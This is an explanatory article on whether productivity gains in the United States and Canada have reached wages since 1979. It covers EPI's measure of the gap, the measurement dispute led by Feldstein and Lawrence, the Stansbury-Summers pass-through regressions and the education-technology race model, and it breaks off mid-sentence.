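# Productivity and pay: whether the gains from new technology in firms reach wages

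## Productivity, pay and the gap since 1979

Labor productivity is output per hour of work. When it rises, an economy can afford to pay people more for the same hours. For about three decades after the Second World War, American pay rose nearly as fast as productivity. Since 1979, output per hour has almost doubled, even after allowing for wear on machines and buildings, while the hourly pay of typical workers has risen by about a third. Workers without a college degree have done worse.

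Technology could raise or lower wages. New machines and software account for much of the growth in productivity, which should raise pay, but they can also do work that firms used to pay people to do. Economists have studied whether robots, automation and now AI raise pay at the firms that install them, and whether they help explain the national gap. Their studies cover firms, individual workers, industries and local labor markets, and some of their disagreements arise from differences in what they measured.

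### Why economists expect pay to follow productivity

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in *Productivity and Costs, Second Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026), calculates labor productivity by dividing real output by the hours of everyone who works, including the self-employed and unpaid family members. Output per hour goes up when a factory buys better equipment, when managers reorganize a warehouse, when idle capacity comes back into use, and when the workforce becomes more skilled. The statistic doesn't separate these causes, so a rise in labor productivity doesn't show that people are working harder or that any particular machine caused the increase.

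Net productivity is value added per hour minus depreciation. If a bakery adds $100 of value in an hour and its ovens lose $10 of value in the same hour, only $90 is left to divide between the bakers and the owner. Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers, in *Productivity and Pay in the United States and Canada* (2021), prefer the net measure for this reason and because the rate of depreciation has been rising since the mid-1970s.

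Productivity is compared with compensation, which means wages plus benefits such as employer-paid health insurance and pensions. Benefits made up about 32% of the average worker's compensation in June 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Real Wage Trends, 1979 to 2019* (2020), so wages and compensation can change at different rates. Between 2007 and 2014 the median wage fell while total compensation barely changed, mainly because health insurance got more expensive.

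Pay can be expected to follow productivity because firms compete for workers. Suppose an hour of a machinist's work brings a firm $40 and costs it $30. The firm and its competitors can all gain by hiring more machinists, so they bid up the wage until the last hour they buy costs about what it brings in. If a new technique then raises what that hour brings in, they start bidding again. Greenspon and colleagues note that this happens only if the supply of workers is not perfectly elastic. If firms could find unlimited numbers of people at the going wage, they would expand without raising it.

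There is also a piece of plain accounting. The labor share is the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation, so

$$\text{average pay per hour} = \text{labor share} \times \text{output per hour}.$$

If the labor share holds steady, average pay must grow exactly as fast as productivity when both are adjusted for inflation with the same price index. But neither this accounting nor firms' bidding for workers guarantees that a worker in the middle of the pay scale gets the average raise.

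### How large the gap is

The most widely cited measure of the gap comes from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank that argues for stronger unions and a higher minimum wage. *The Productivity–Pay Gap* (2026) compares the net productivity of the whole economy, including government and nonprofits, with the average hourly compensation of production and nonsupervisory workers. This group makes up roughly 80% of private-sector workers and excludes executives and other managers. EPI adjusts both series for inflation and sets them to 100 at the start of 1948. The latest update, in *The widening productivity-pay gap*, runs to the third quarter of 2026.

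| Period | Net productivity | Pay of nonsupervisory workers |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter 1948 to last quarter 1979 | 100 to 216.8 (+117%, or 2.5% a year) | 100 to 190.7 (+91%, or 2.1% a year) |
| Last quarter 1979 to third quarter 2026 | 216.8 to 424.8 (+96%, or 1.4% a year) | 190.7 to 253.8 (+33%, or 0.6% a year) |

Since the end of 1979, productivity has risen to 1.96 times its starting level and pay to 1.33 times. Pay would be about 47% higher had it kept pace. The gap is still widening, as the same calculation gives 45% using the edition EPI published in July, which stopped at the first quarter of 2026. Typical pay rose 83% as fast as productivity before 1979 and about 43% as fast afterwards, a comparison that appears in the American Federation of Teachers' *Wages, Inequality, and the Roots of America's Affordability Crisis*.

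The year 1979 is a convenient starting point because it was a peak of the business cycle, but pay had begun to fall behind productivity earlier. The productivity and pay indexes both stood at 146.2 in the third quarter of 1960. By early 1973 productivity had reached 214.8 and pay only 193.8, and both then changed little for the rest of the decade. Measuring from 1973 instead therefore makes little difference (productivity rose 98% and pay 31%). After 1979 productivity began climbing again, but pay drifted down through the 1980s and didn't return to its late-1979 level until the last quarter of 1997, by which time productivity was 22% higher.

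The table also shows that productivity grew about one percentage point a year more slowly after 1979 than before, while pay growth slowed by about 1.4 points. Even if typical pay had kept pace with productivity, it would have risen much more slowly than in the postwar decades. The gap is a real loss, but it is only part of why pay growth has disappointed people.

Greenspon and colleagues call this pattern divergence, meaning that productivity grows faster than pay and a gap opens between their levels. They use delinkage for a stronger claim, that extra productivity growth no longer brings any extra pay growth, other things equal. Divergence can happen without delinkage if something unrelated to productivity is holding pay down. Economists have long disagreed about what that might be. EPI blames policy choices that weakened workers, while other economists blame machines or a handful of dominant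 firms.

### The three parts of the gap

Arithmetic can show where the missing pay went, though not why. An invented economy has five people, who each work one hour. In the earlier year they produce $250, net of depreciation, or $50 an hour. They receive 60% of this, or $150, as pay, and earn $20, $22, $24, $30 and $54. Average pay is $30, and median pay, which the person in the middle earns, is $24.

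Some years later, output per hour has risen 60%, to $80, valued at the prices producers charge for everything the economy makes. Consumer prices have risen faster than those producer prices, so the same output buys households only $75 worth of what they consume. Workers now receive 56% of that $75 instead of 60%, which is $42 an hour on average. Their pay has also spread out, and the five now earn $24, $27, $30, $39 and $90.

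| Invented economy, per hour | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at producer prices | $50 | $80 | +60% |
| Output at consumer prices | $50 | $75 | +50% |
| Average pay | $30 | $42 | +40% |
| Median pay | $24 | $30 | +25% |

The gap between productivity and median pay is 35 points. Prices account for 10 of them, the falling labor share for another 10, and rising inequality among earners for 15. In symbols, with $Y$ for net output in dollars, $H$ for hours, $P_y$ and $P_c$ for producer and consumer prices, $\bar w$ for average pay and $w_m$ for median pay:

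$$\frac{w_m}{P_c} \;=\; \frac{Y}{P_y H}\;\times\;\frac{P_y}{P_c}\;\times\;\frac{\bar w H}{Y}\;\times\;\frac{w_m}{\bar w}$$

The left side is what the median worker can buy with an hour's pay. The right side contains productivity, the price ratio, the labor share and the ratio of median to average pay. The equation holds by definition, so any gap that opens between productivity and median pay must come from a change in at least one of the last three terms.

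EPI's *Growing inequalities, reflecting growing employer power, have generated a productivity–pay gap* does this calculation for the United States from 1979 to 2019. Net productivity rose 72% at producer prices and 59.7% at consumer prices, while average compensation rose 48% and median compensation about 16%. Widening inequality among earners accounts for 62.2% of the gap in annual growth between net productivity and median compensation, the fall in the labor share for 18.8%, and the difference between price indexes for 19.0%. If median compensation had grown as fast as productivity at consumer prices, it would have been $32.71 an hour in 2019 instead of $23.72.

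The mix changed a great deal within those forty years.

| Share of the gap | 1979–1995 | 1995–2000 | 2000–2007 | 2007–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality among earners | 66.2% | 105.1% | 41.9% | 47.6% |
| Falling labor share | 12.7% | −51.5% | 50.4% | 44.0% |
| Consumer against producer prices | 21.1% | 46.5% | 7.7% | 8.4% |

The labor share rose in the late 1990s, so its entry is negative. Average pay grew faster than productivity at consumer prices, but inequality more than offset the benefit for the median worker. The labor share explained about half of the gap after 2000, up from a minor part before. An explanation that covers only inequality between workers, or only the split between workers and owners, will therefore fit some decades but not others.

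The price term is odd because producer prices cover machinery and computers, which have become much cheaper and which households mostly don't buy. EPI leaves open whether this is a technicality or something more interesting. Its headline series removes the price term by applying consumer prices to both productivity and pay, so the 47% shortfall includes only inequality and the labor share. Analysts who use other price indexes and pay measures get smaller gaps.

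### Three groups that are easy to confuse

Writers who refer to "typical" workers may mean any of three groups. The median worker is the one in the middle of the pay scale. Production and nonsupervisory workers are a job category that covers about four-fifths of the private workforce, including hospital nurses with degrees, and their pay is an average across the group. Workers without a four-year degree are an education group, and some of them are managers.

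The median worker and the nonsupervisory average happen to tell nearly the same story. From 1979 to 2019 compensation rose 15.8% for the median worker and 13.7% for nonsupervisory workers on EPI's figures. Workers without degrees are another matter. EPI's *State of Working America Wages 2024* gives median hourly wages, without benefits, in 2024 dollars:

| Median hourly wage | 1979 | 2019 | 2024 | Change, 1979–2024 |
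|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | $19.29 | $23.52 | $24.87 | +29% |
| Less than a four-year degree | $18.25 | $19.08 | $20.13 | +10% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | $28.05 | $36.09 | $37.32 | +33% |
| Men | $24.23 | $25.48 | $26.90 | +11% |
| Women | $15.28 | $22.90 less $1.36, or $21.54 | $22.90 | +50% |

Women's median wage stood at $21.54 in 2019 and gained another $1.36 by 2024.

The median for all workers rose 29% while the median for those without degrees, the larger group, rose only 10%, because more people now have degrees. The median worker in 2024 is more likely to be a graduate than the median worker in 1979 was, so part of the overall rise comes from the growing share of graduates and not from raises within either group. This shift probably also makes pay growth for workers without degrees look somewhat worse than it was for comparable people, since some of those who would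 have earned the most without a degree now get one. Neither series follows individuals over time.

The college premium, or how much more graduates earn than workers without a degree, rose from 54% in 1979 to 89% in 2019 on these medians, then fell to 85% in 2024. The Congressional Research Service, which compares graduates with people who have a high school diploma or less, finds that most of the increase came before 2000. It also finds that real wages for the less-educated group fell between 1979 and 2019 at the top, middle and bottom of its pay range.

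The median man's wage rose very little, if at all, between 1979 and 2019. The Congressional Research Service finds that it fell 3.0%, while EPI's figures show a rise of about 5%. Both draw on the same government survey, but they cover different age ranges and use different price indexes, and the choice of index affects the result.

Women's median wage rose from 63% of men's in 1979 to 85% in 2024. Education hasn't closed the remaining gap. In 2024, women with some college averaged $23.69 an hour, less than the $25.91 that men with only a high school diploma earned, according to EPI's *Women are paid less than men at every education level*.

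The 10th-percentile wage, which nine in ten workers exceed, was 16% below its 1979 level in the mid-1980s and has been consistently above that level only since 2015. It rose 15.3% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 5.8% for the median wage, as employers rushed to rehire after the pandemic. Wages for workers without degrees grew 1.1% a year over those five years, up from 0.1% a year over the previous forty.

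That recovery has stalled. EPI's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* puts the 10th-percentile wage at $14.56 in 2025, down 0.3% from 2024, and the median at $25.67, up 0.8%. From 1979 to 2025, wages rose almost as much at the 10th percentile (28.6%) as at the median (30.0%), but far more at the 90th (64.1%).

### The labor share in 2026

The three-part split ends in 2019, so the labor share is the best guide to the years after that. It was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947 (BLS, *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2026, Revised*, 2026). The September release had put the second quarter at 52.8%, also a record low at the time. In early 2000 the share was 63.9% (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026).

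Over the year to the third quarter, productivity in the nonfarm business sector rose 2.4% and real hourly compensation rose 0.7%. The split of income between workers and owners probably explains more of the widening gap between productivity and pay since 2019 than it did in the 1980s, because low wages have been catching up with middle wages and the labor share is at a record low.

The BLS figure covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP, though news stories often describe it as a share of GDP. It includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn for their labor. The Commerce Department measures employee pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, which covers the whole economy. That share was 49.6% in the third quarter, and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 is on course to be the only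 year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. Corporate profits meanwhile reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

AI may not be the main cause of these numbers. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains so far mostly to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending (Roytburg 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). That is one economist's judgment, but the timing supports at least part of it, since the labor share had already fallen several points before 2019.

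### One firm and the whole economy

Pass-through is the share of a gain in productivity or profit that goes to wages. Economists measure it for single firms and for whole economies, and the two numbers need not agree.

Suppose a warehouse with 100 workers, in a city where 100,000 people have jobs, installs a sorting system and earns an extra $10,000 a year per worker. If its workers could easily find equivalent jobs elsewhere, and the warehouse could easily replace them, it has no need to pay more than the going wage. It might still raise pay by $500 to keep people happy, in which case pass-through at the firm, the share of the gain that reaches wages, is 5%. If every employer in the city makes a similar improvement, they all want to expand and compete for the same 100,000 people, and the going wage might rise by $6,000. Pass-through across the city is then 60%, although each firm's gain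 alone would have raised its own workers' pay only slightly.

Pass-through can also be higher at the firm than across the city. The warehouse might share half of its gain, $5,000 per worker, because its workers have a strong union or skills that are expensive to teach newcomers. If it won its extra business from a competitor across town, which then lays people off, average pay in the city may hardly move, so pass-through would be 50% at the firm but close to zero city-wide.

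Greenspon and colleagues have some evidence that the link between productivity and pay depends on the size of the economy. They find that an extra percentage point of productivity growth in the United States as a whole goes with 0.6 to 0.8 points of extra growth in average pay, but that the link is substantially weaker for regions of the country. They suggest this is because wider markets set pay in a small, open economy. That explanation would apply even more strongly to a firm, which is smaller and more open than any region.

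A study that compares firms using a new technology with firms that haven't adopted it measures only how much more the adopters pay than their competitors. In the example where the whole city gets a $6,000 raise, comparing one warehouse with another would show almost no pass-through.

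## The view that pay still rises with productivity

Some economists think the link between productivity and pay never broke. They argue that much of the gap between their growth rates comes from comparing mismatched figures, and that pay still grows faster when productivity does. Most of them agree that the typical worker has done poorly since the 1970s, but they look for causes other than productivity growth.

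### One price index and everyone's pay

Martin Feldstein, in *Did Wages Reflect Growth in Productivity?* (2008), starts from the idea that competing firms bid pay up to what an extra hour of work brings in. That amount is the extra output from the hour multiplied by the price the firm gets for it:

$$w = P \times MPL, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{w}{P} = MPL$$

Here $w$ is hourly pay in dollars, $P$ is the price of the firm's product, and $MPL$ is the marginal product of labor, the output that one more hour adds. The prices workers pay in shops don't enter the equation. Feldstein concludes that anyone testing the theory should adjust pay with the same producer price index that statisticians use to adjust productivity.

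Suppose output per hour doubles at a computer factory while the price of a computer halves. An hour of work brings in as many dollars as before, so the firm has no reason to pay more. The worker's pay now buys twice as many computers, matching the rise in productivity, but only the same amount of groceries.

Feldstein finds that output per hour in nonfarm business grew 1.9% a year from 1970 to 2006. Compensation per hour grew 1.7% a year when adjusted for inflation with the same price index as output, and 1.2% a year when adjusted with the consumer price index (CPI). Compounded over 36 years, these rates raise productivity by about 97% and compensation by about 83% or 54%, depending on the index. Counting only wages widens the gap by about another 0.3 points a year, because benefits grew faster than wages.

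He also pointed out that employees received 66% of national income in 1970 and 64% in 2006, so workers as a group had roughly kept their share. This part of his case is weaker now, because the BLS labor share, which covers nonfarm business, has since fallen to a record low.

Lawrence (2016), in *Does Productivity Still Determine Worker Compensation?*, examined a common chart that compares gross output per hour in the business sector with the CPI-adjusted hourly wages of production and nonsupervisory workers. On this chart, productivity rose 124% between 1970 and 2012, while the wage rose 26 cents in 1982–84 dollars. Michael Strain's *The Link Between Wages and Productivity Is Strong* (2019) reports how much of the 2013 gap each of Lawrence's changes to the chart removed.

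| Change to the chart | Share of the 2013 gap removed |
|---|---|
| Net output of the whole economy, per full-time-equivalent worker | 20% |
| Compensation instead of wages | 8.2% |
| Managers and professionals included, with a broader measure of earnings | 30% |
| Producer prices instead of consumer prices | 35% |

Together these changes remove about 93% of the gap. With these adjustments, productivity and pay grow together from 1970 to 2001 and separate afterwards, especially after the 2008 recession. *Workers' Compensation* (Sherk 2016), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, gives a similar result for the private sector, with average productivity up 81% since 1973 and average compensation up 78%.

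### Why EPI chooses differently

EPI's own data show nearly the same thing. The figures below come from EPI's *Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker's Pay* (2015), and the two marked "about" were calculated by compounding its annual growth rates.

| Series, 1973–2014 | Growth |
|---|---|
| Gross productivity | about 86% |
| Net productivity | 72.2% |
| Average compensation, producer prices | 63.3% |
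| Average compensation, consumer prices | 42.5% |
| Median compensation, consumer prices | 8.7% |
| Median wage without benefits, consumer prices | about 4% |

Gross productivity and the median wage are about 82 points apart. Subtracting depreciation closes 14 of those points and counting benefits closes 5, and nobody in the debate objects to either change. The disputed changes are using producer prices, which closes another 21 points, and using the average instead of the median, which closes 34. All four changes together leave a gap of about 9 points.

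EPI uses median or nonsupervisory pay because it wants to know whether growth reaches most workers. The average includes chief executives and bankers, so if their pay rises sharply, the average can keep up with productivity while most people's pay doesn't. EPI uses consumer prices because they determine how much workers can buy with their pay.

The comparison also depends on which consumer price measure is used to adjust pay for inflation. Greenspon and colleagues find that average American compensation kept pace with productivity between 1961 and 2019 when they use the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index, which allows for people switching to cheaper goods as prices change. With the CPI, compensation grew about 41 percentage points less than productivity. But pay in the middle grew slowly even when adjusted with the PCE index. Strain cites a calculation by the economist Bruce Sacerdote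 that nonsupervisory wages rose 24% on that index from 1975 to 2015, or about half a percent a year.

Both sides' arithmetic is correct, but they are answering different questions. Feldstein asks whether firms pay for labor in line with what it produces, and producer prices and average pay suit that question. EPI asks whether a typical family can buy more, and Feldstein himself says that consumer prices are the right choice for measuring living standards. The disagreement does not follow political lines exactly. In a 2015 post for the left-leaning think tank CEPR, Dean Baker agreed that average pay had kept up with productivity until around the 2008 recession, and described wage stagnation as a transfer from factory workers and shop assistants to doctors, bankers and chief executives.

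Nobody can directly settle whether the typical worker's output has kept pace with the national average, because there is no way to record what most individual workers add to output. Strain suggests that the productivity of highly paid workers may have grown faster than everyone else's, in which case their faster pay growth is what the theory predicts. EPI thinks it unlikely that the typical worker's productivity has stagnated, because even the lowest-paid workers have much more education and experience than their counterparts in the 1970s. According to a column in the Star Tribune, the Stanford economist Edward Lazear found that low-, middle- and high-wage workers in rich countries all gain when average productivity rises. He also argued that comparing each group's pay with its own productivity is the better test of whether people are paid for what they produce.

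### Does pay speed up when productivity does?

The measurement argument is about the size of the gap. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers, two of the economists behind the 2021 study of the United States and Canada, had earlier asked a different question in *Productivity and Pay: Is the Link Broken?* (2017). They accepted that typical pay had fallen far behind, and looked at whether it still grew faster in the years when productivity grew faster. Their regression, in the form the 2021 study uses, is

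$$\overline{\Delta \log \text{pay}}_t = \alpha + \beta\,\overline{\Delta \log \text{productivity}}_t + \gamma\,\bar u_t + \delta\,\bar u_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

A change in logs is roughly a percentage growth rate, $u$ is the unemployment rate, and a bar over a variable marks its three-year average. The coefficient $\beta$ is the extra pay growth that goes with one extra percentage point of productivity growth. A $\beta$ of 1 means the gain passes through to pay in full, and a $\beta$ of 0 means productivity and pay have delinked.

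They average over three years because firms don't change pay often, and employers and workers need time to notice that output per hour has gone up. They control for unemployment because workers bargain from a weaker position when jobs are scarce. A recession can also change measured productivity, for instance if firms lay off their least productive workers first. Without the control, the effects of a business cycle could look like a link between productivity and pay.

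Pay can fall far behind productivity even when $\beta$ is 1. Suppose median pay always grows one percentage point a year more slowly than productivity. When productivity grows 1%, pay is flat, and when productivity grows 3%, pay grows 2%. Each extra point of productivity growth brings a full extra point of pay growth, so $\beta$ is 1, and the constant one-point shortfall appears in $\alpha$. After forty years, pay is about a third lower than if it had kept pace with productivity.

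Stansbury and Summers found that from 1973 to 2016, an extra point of productivity growth went with 0.7 to 1 point of extra growth in median and average compensation, and 0.4 to 0.7 points for production and nonsupervisory workers. In the draft that Strain discusses, the estimate for the median was 0.73, which was statistically different from zero but not from one. The estimate for nonsupervisory workers was 0.53, which was statistically different from both, so their pay rose with productivity but less than one for one. On the economics website VoxEU, Stansbury and Summers concluded that typical workers would probably have done substantially worse if productivity had grown more slowly.

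Feldstein had run a simpler regression on data from 1947 to 2006. An extra 1% of productivity went with 0.79% more pay in the same year, and 0.94% more when he included effects over the next two years. But he measured both in current dollars, so part of the 0.94% may reflect pay and prices rising together in inflationary years. Stansbury and Summers avoid this problem by adjusting for inflation first.

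### EPI's reply

EPI responded to the first draft in *New paper on pay-productivity link does not overturn EPI findings*. That draft controlled for the change in unemployment. EPI reran the regression for production and nonsupervisory workers with the level of unemployment, which is more usual in studies of wage growth, and the coefficient for 1975 to 2014 fell from 0.6 to 0.5. After EPI also dropped the late 1990s, when productivity and pay both grew fast, the coefficient fell to 0.3 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

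The revision mattered little, since Stansbury and Summers switched to the level of unemployment in later versions and still found a link. The sensitivity to the late 1990s is more serious, because much of the evidence for nonsupervisory workers came from one short boom, when unemployment was also very low.

EPI argued more broadly that other influences on pay also changed after the mid-1970s. Unemployment averaged about 1.8 percentage points higher in 1975–2014 than in 1950–1973, and EPI's regression links higher unemployment to slower pay growth. The regression's constant term also fell, from 2.5% a year in the earlier period to about zero in the later one, so pay no longer had an upward trend independent of productivity and unemployment. EPI attributes this to policy, including the Federal Reserve's tolerance of high unemployment, weak protection for unions and a minimum wage that didn't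 keep up with inflation.

The two sides agree on most of the facts. Both think productivity growth pushes typical pay up and something else has pushed it down. Stansbury and Summers stress that faster productivity growth would still help, while EPI stresses that it wouldn't be enough. The regression can't identify what has pushed pay down, but Stansbury and Summers later argued that it was mainly a loss of worker power.

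Higher pay may also raise productivity. EPI's *Looking for evidence of wage-led productivity growth* finds that when workers' share of corporate income rises, productivity tends to grow faster over the next two years. Employers who have to pay more may look harder for ways to save labor. If so, not all of the correlation between pay and productivity comes from productivity raising pay.

### The weaker link after 1997

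Greenspon and colleagues extended the American data to 2019. Across their main specifications, an extra point of productivity growth went with 0.5 to 0.7 points of extra median pay growth and 0.3 to 0.9 points for production and nonsupervisory workers. The results depend heavily on the period. These are their estimates of $\beta$ with pay adjusted by the PCE index:

| Pay measure | 1948–2019 | 1973–2019 | 1997–2019 |
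|---|---|---|---|
| Average, everyone employed | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Median | no data before 1973 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Production and nonsupervisory | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

The link between productivity and average pay has held up fairly well. It has weakened for typical workers, and for nonsupervisory workers it has almost disappeared after 1997. Statistical tests find a break in the relationship for both measures of typical pay but not for average pay. In their VoxEU summary, the three economists write that pay grows close to one point faster for each extra point of productivity growth on all three measures, a stronger claim than this table supports.

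The estimates in the last column are imprecise because they use only 20 overlapping three-year windows. The standard error on the median estimate is 0.20, so anything from about zero to 0.7 is plausible. Errors in the pay data could also be lowering the estimates. Surveys record typical workers' wages but not their benefits, so the researchers scale wages up by the national ratio of compensation to wages, and that adjustment has grown over time.

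The link between productivity and pay weakened differently in the 2000s and the 2010s. In the early 2000s productivity grew quickly and pay didn't follow, as the pessimists would expect. In the 2010s productivity growth collapsed and pay growth fell much less. A low $\beta$ therefore partly reflects a decade in which pay grew faster than the productivity figures would have predicted, though this gives little reason to expect faster productivity growth to raise typical pay.

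These estimates stop in 2019, before the pandemic, the inflation that followed it and the spread of generative AI. It isn't clear whether including later years would raise or lower them. Low-paid workers' wages rose quickly in the hiring rush after the pandemic, but over the past year average pay has again grown much more slowly than productivity. A three-year average smooths out a single year like that, and it would take several such years to change the long-run estimate much.

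### Canada

The Canadian results support this view less strongly. From 1961 to 2019, each extra percentage point of productivity growth went with 0.4 to 0.5 points of extra growth in average pay when Greenspon and colleagues used a consumer price index comparable to the PCE. They could rule out both zero and one. For the years from 1997, the estimate was only 0.2 to 0.3, and they couldn't distinguish it from zero.

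Canada has no long series for nonsupervisory workers, so they built one from the wages of hourly-paid workers in manufacturing, mining, construction, laundries, and hotels and restaurants. On this measure, $\beta$ is about 1 for the whole period but about −0.5 from 1997 to 2019. They also get negative estimates from the median series but advise caution, because that series depends on a poor measure of hours worked.

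Their preferred explanation is that Canada, like a region of the United States, is a small, open economy. It is less than one-eleventh the size of the American economy, and trade is more than twice as large a share of its output as it is in the United States. World commodity prices and foreign demand can change Canadian pay when Canadian productivity stays the same, which would hide the link between pay and productivity in the data. Their estimates for the eight American regions, several of which are about Canada's size, are mostly around 0.5, close to the Canadian estimate.

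That comparison supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. People move between American regions far more easily than between Canada and other countries, and if enough of them moved toward higher wages, a region's pay would stop following its own productivity. This may be why the regional link is weak, and it applies much less to Canada.

Comparing the two countries also directly tests whether productivity growth raises the pay of middle earners. From 1976 to 2019, net productivity grew 1.3% a year in the United States and 1.0% in Canada. Average pay also grew faster in the United States, but median pay grew at about the same rate in both countries because inequality among earners increased much more in the United States. In years when the American lead in productivity growth was one percentage point larger, its lead in average pay growth was 0.2 to 0.5 points larger, but the researchers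 find no such effect on median pay.

### Does faster productivity growth widen the gap?

Stansbury and Summers also tested whether technology caused the gap. New machines might raise productivity while holding down pay by reducing the demand for ordinary workers. If this were the main cause, the gap should widen fastest when productivity grows fastest, with the labor share falling faster and average pay pulling away from median pay faster. They found little sign of either over the postwar decades, and concluded that technology was probably not the main cause.

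The figures in EPI's 2015 report allow a rough version of the same check.

| Period | Net productivity growth, per year | How fast productivity outgrew median compensation, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1979 | 0.94% | 0.63 points |
| 1979–1995 | 1.17% | 1.25 points |
| 1995–2000 | 2.11% | 0.92 points |
| 2000–2007 | 1.90% | 1.34 points |
| 2007–2014 | 0.91% | 1.22 points |

Productivity grew fastest in the late 1990s, when the gap between productivity and pay was widening more slowly than in the previous sixteen years. After 2007, productivity grew about half as fast as in 2000–2007, yet the gap widened at nearly the same pace. Five periods are too few to establish much, but they show little sign of a technology that raises productivity and widens the gap at the same time.

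The test is good evidence against theories in which the technologies behind the big surges in productivity also held down typical pay within a few years, but it is much weaker evidence against other theories. Suppose a shop pays a cashier $20 an hour and a checkout machine can do the work for $19. Replacing the cashier saves the shop only a dollar an hour, so productivity hardly rises, but the job disappears just as it would if the machine cost $5 an hour. Many such machines could reduce demand for cashiers across the country without causing a productivity surge that the regression could detect. Some economists estimate that automation since 1980 raised productivity very little.

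Timing is another problem. If a technology spread at an even pace for forty years and lowered typical pay a little each year, its effect would appear in the constant term $\alpha$, among the unexplained "other factors", even if it caused the whole gap. And if workers' pay falls behind only a decade after firms install the machines, a three-year window is too short to capture the effect.

Productivity growth also has many causes, and $\beta$ averages over them. Greenspon and colleagues note that a labor-replacing technology may affect typical pay differently from a rise in export prices or another kind of technical change. A $\beta$ of 0.7 could mean that workers get 70% of the gain from every source of productivity growth, or that they get all of the gain from most sources but nothing, or even a pay cut, from one, such as automation.

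## The view that technology cut demand for workers without degrees

Stansbury and Summers doubted that technology was the main cause of the gap between productivity and pay. Other economists think technology widened the gap by changing which workers firms want to hire, an effect that Stansbury and Summers's test would not detect.

Some supporters of this view argue that technology keeps raising demand for graduates, so the college premium rises whenever the supply of graduates grows too slowly to keep up. Others argue that machines take over particular tasks, and the people who did them lose pay. Both accounts can explain a rising college premium, but the second can more easily explain why real pay fell for many workers without degrees.

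### The race between education and technology

Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz gave the older account its name in their book *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008). New technology raises the demand for educated workers, schools and colleges raise the supply, and the college premium depends on which grows faster. The equation behind the book comes from Katz and Kevin Murphy's *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963–1987* (1992):

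$$\ln\frac{w_H}{w_L} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left[D_t - \ln\frac{H_t}{L_t}\right]$$

Here $w_H$ and $w_L$ are the hourly pay of graduates and of workers without degrees, $H$ and $L$ are the hours the two groups work, and $D$ is firms' relative demand for graduates. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily firms can swap one kind of worker for the other.

Nobody can observe $D$ directly, so Katz and Murphy assumed that it grew at a constant rate and estimated that rate from the data:

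$$\ln\frac{w_H}{w_L} = \text{constant} + 0.033\,t - 0.709\,\ln\frac{H_t}{L_t}$$

With no change in supply, technology raises graduates' relative pay by about 3.3% a year. Graduates' hours have to grow about 4.7% a year faster than other workers' to hold the premium steady. If they grow only 2% faster, relative pay rises by about 1.9% a year. The coefficient of 0.709 implies that $\sigma$ is about 1.4.

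The equation works well over long periods. Katz's *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* (2025), a talk at the Jackson Hole conference for central bankers, describes demand for educated workers as growing quickly since the early nineteenth century, while supply grew in surges. High schools spread rapidly after 1910, large numbers of baby boomers left college in the 1970s, and growth in supply slowed sharply after 1980. Katz attributes about three quarters of the difference between 1939–1979 and the years since 1980 to slower growth in supply, and a quarter to faster growth in demand.

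He also argues that technology raised demand for educated workers. Individual plants hired a more educated workforce even while educated workers were getting more expensive, which makes sense only if those workers had become more useful. Industries and firms that invested more in computers and research also employed more skilled people.

### Where the race model stops fitting

The college wage premium grew much more slowly after 2000. Autor, Goldin and Katz estimated in 2020 that a year of college raised pay by 7.6 log points (roughly percent) in 1980, 12.6 in 2000 and 14.1 in 2017. The gain from a year of college therefore rose by a quarter of a point a year before 2000 and by less than a tenth of a point a year afterwards. The supply of graduates was not growing unusually fast, so the equation can match the data only if demand for them grew more slowly. They called this "a puzzling slowdown"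 and dated its start to the early 1990s, in a passage that Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens quote in the *International Productivity Monitor* (2021).

This is awkward for the model because $D$ is whatever remains after the equation accounts for supply, so any path of the premium will fit if $D$ can speed up and slow down freely. The account was persuasive because one steady trend in demand explained several decades. After 1990 it needs a different trend and a reason for the change.

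Economists have proposed several reasons for the slowdown in demand for skilled workers. Katz cites work by Jonathan Vogel that finds a smaller slowdown after accounting for the minimum wage. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, use text data to show that new technologies require skilled workers at first and fewer of them as the technologies age. Invention sped up in the 1970s and slowed in the 2000s. In their model, this produces a 32% rise in the college premium that starts to reverse in the 2010s. The model also accounts for the premium rising mainly in cities, and for young workers before older ones.

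Since the pandemic, the college wage premium has again departed from the model's predictions. Katz suggests remote work by graduates, AI, tight labor markets and inflation as possible causes, without choosing among them. José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín estimate that the log premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to their abstract, which is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). That is a drop in the premium from about 87% to 78%. The usual supply-and-demand calculation then implies the first sustained fall in relative demand for graduates in a series that begins in 1914.

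They link about 28% of the fall to slower wage growth in occupations exposed to generative AI, but describe the link as noncausal. The flattening of the college wage premium began before generative AI. In the Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium*, the economist Leila Bengali describes the premium as flat since 2000 and does not attribute the pattern specifically to AI.

Katz attributes 75% of the rise in wage inequality between 1980 and 2000 to higher returns to education, but only 33% of the rise between 2000 and 2023. Much of the rest of the rise since 1980 came from widening pay gaps among graduates, including the rise of the top 1%.

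### Why the race model struggles with falling wages

The college premium is a ratio, so it can rise while everybody's pay rises. In the production function usually placed behind the race equation, technical progress in fact does raise everybody's pay. Output per period is

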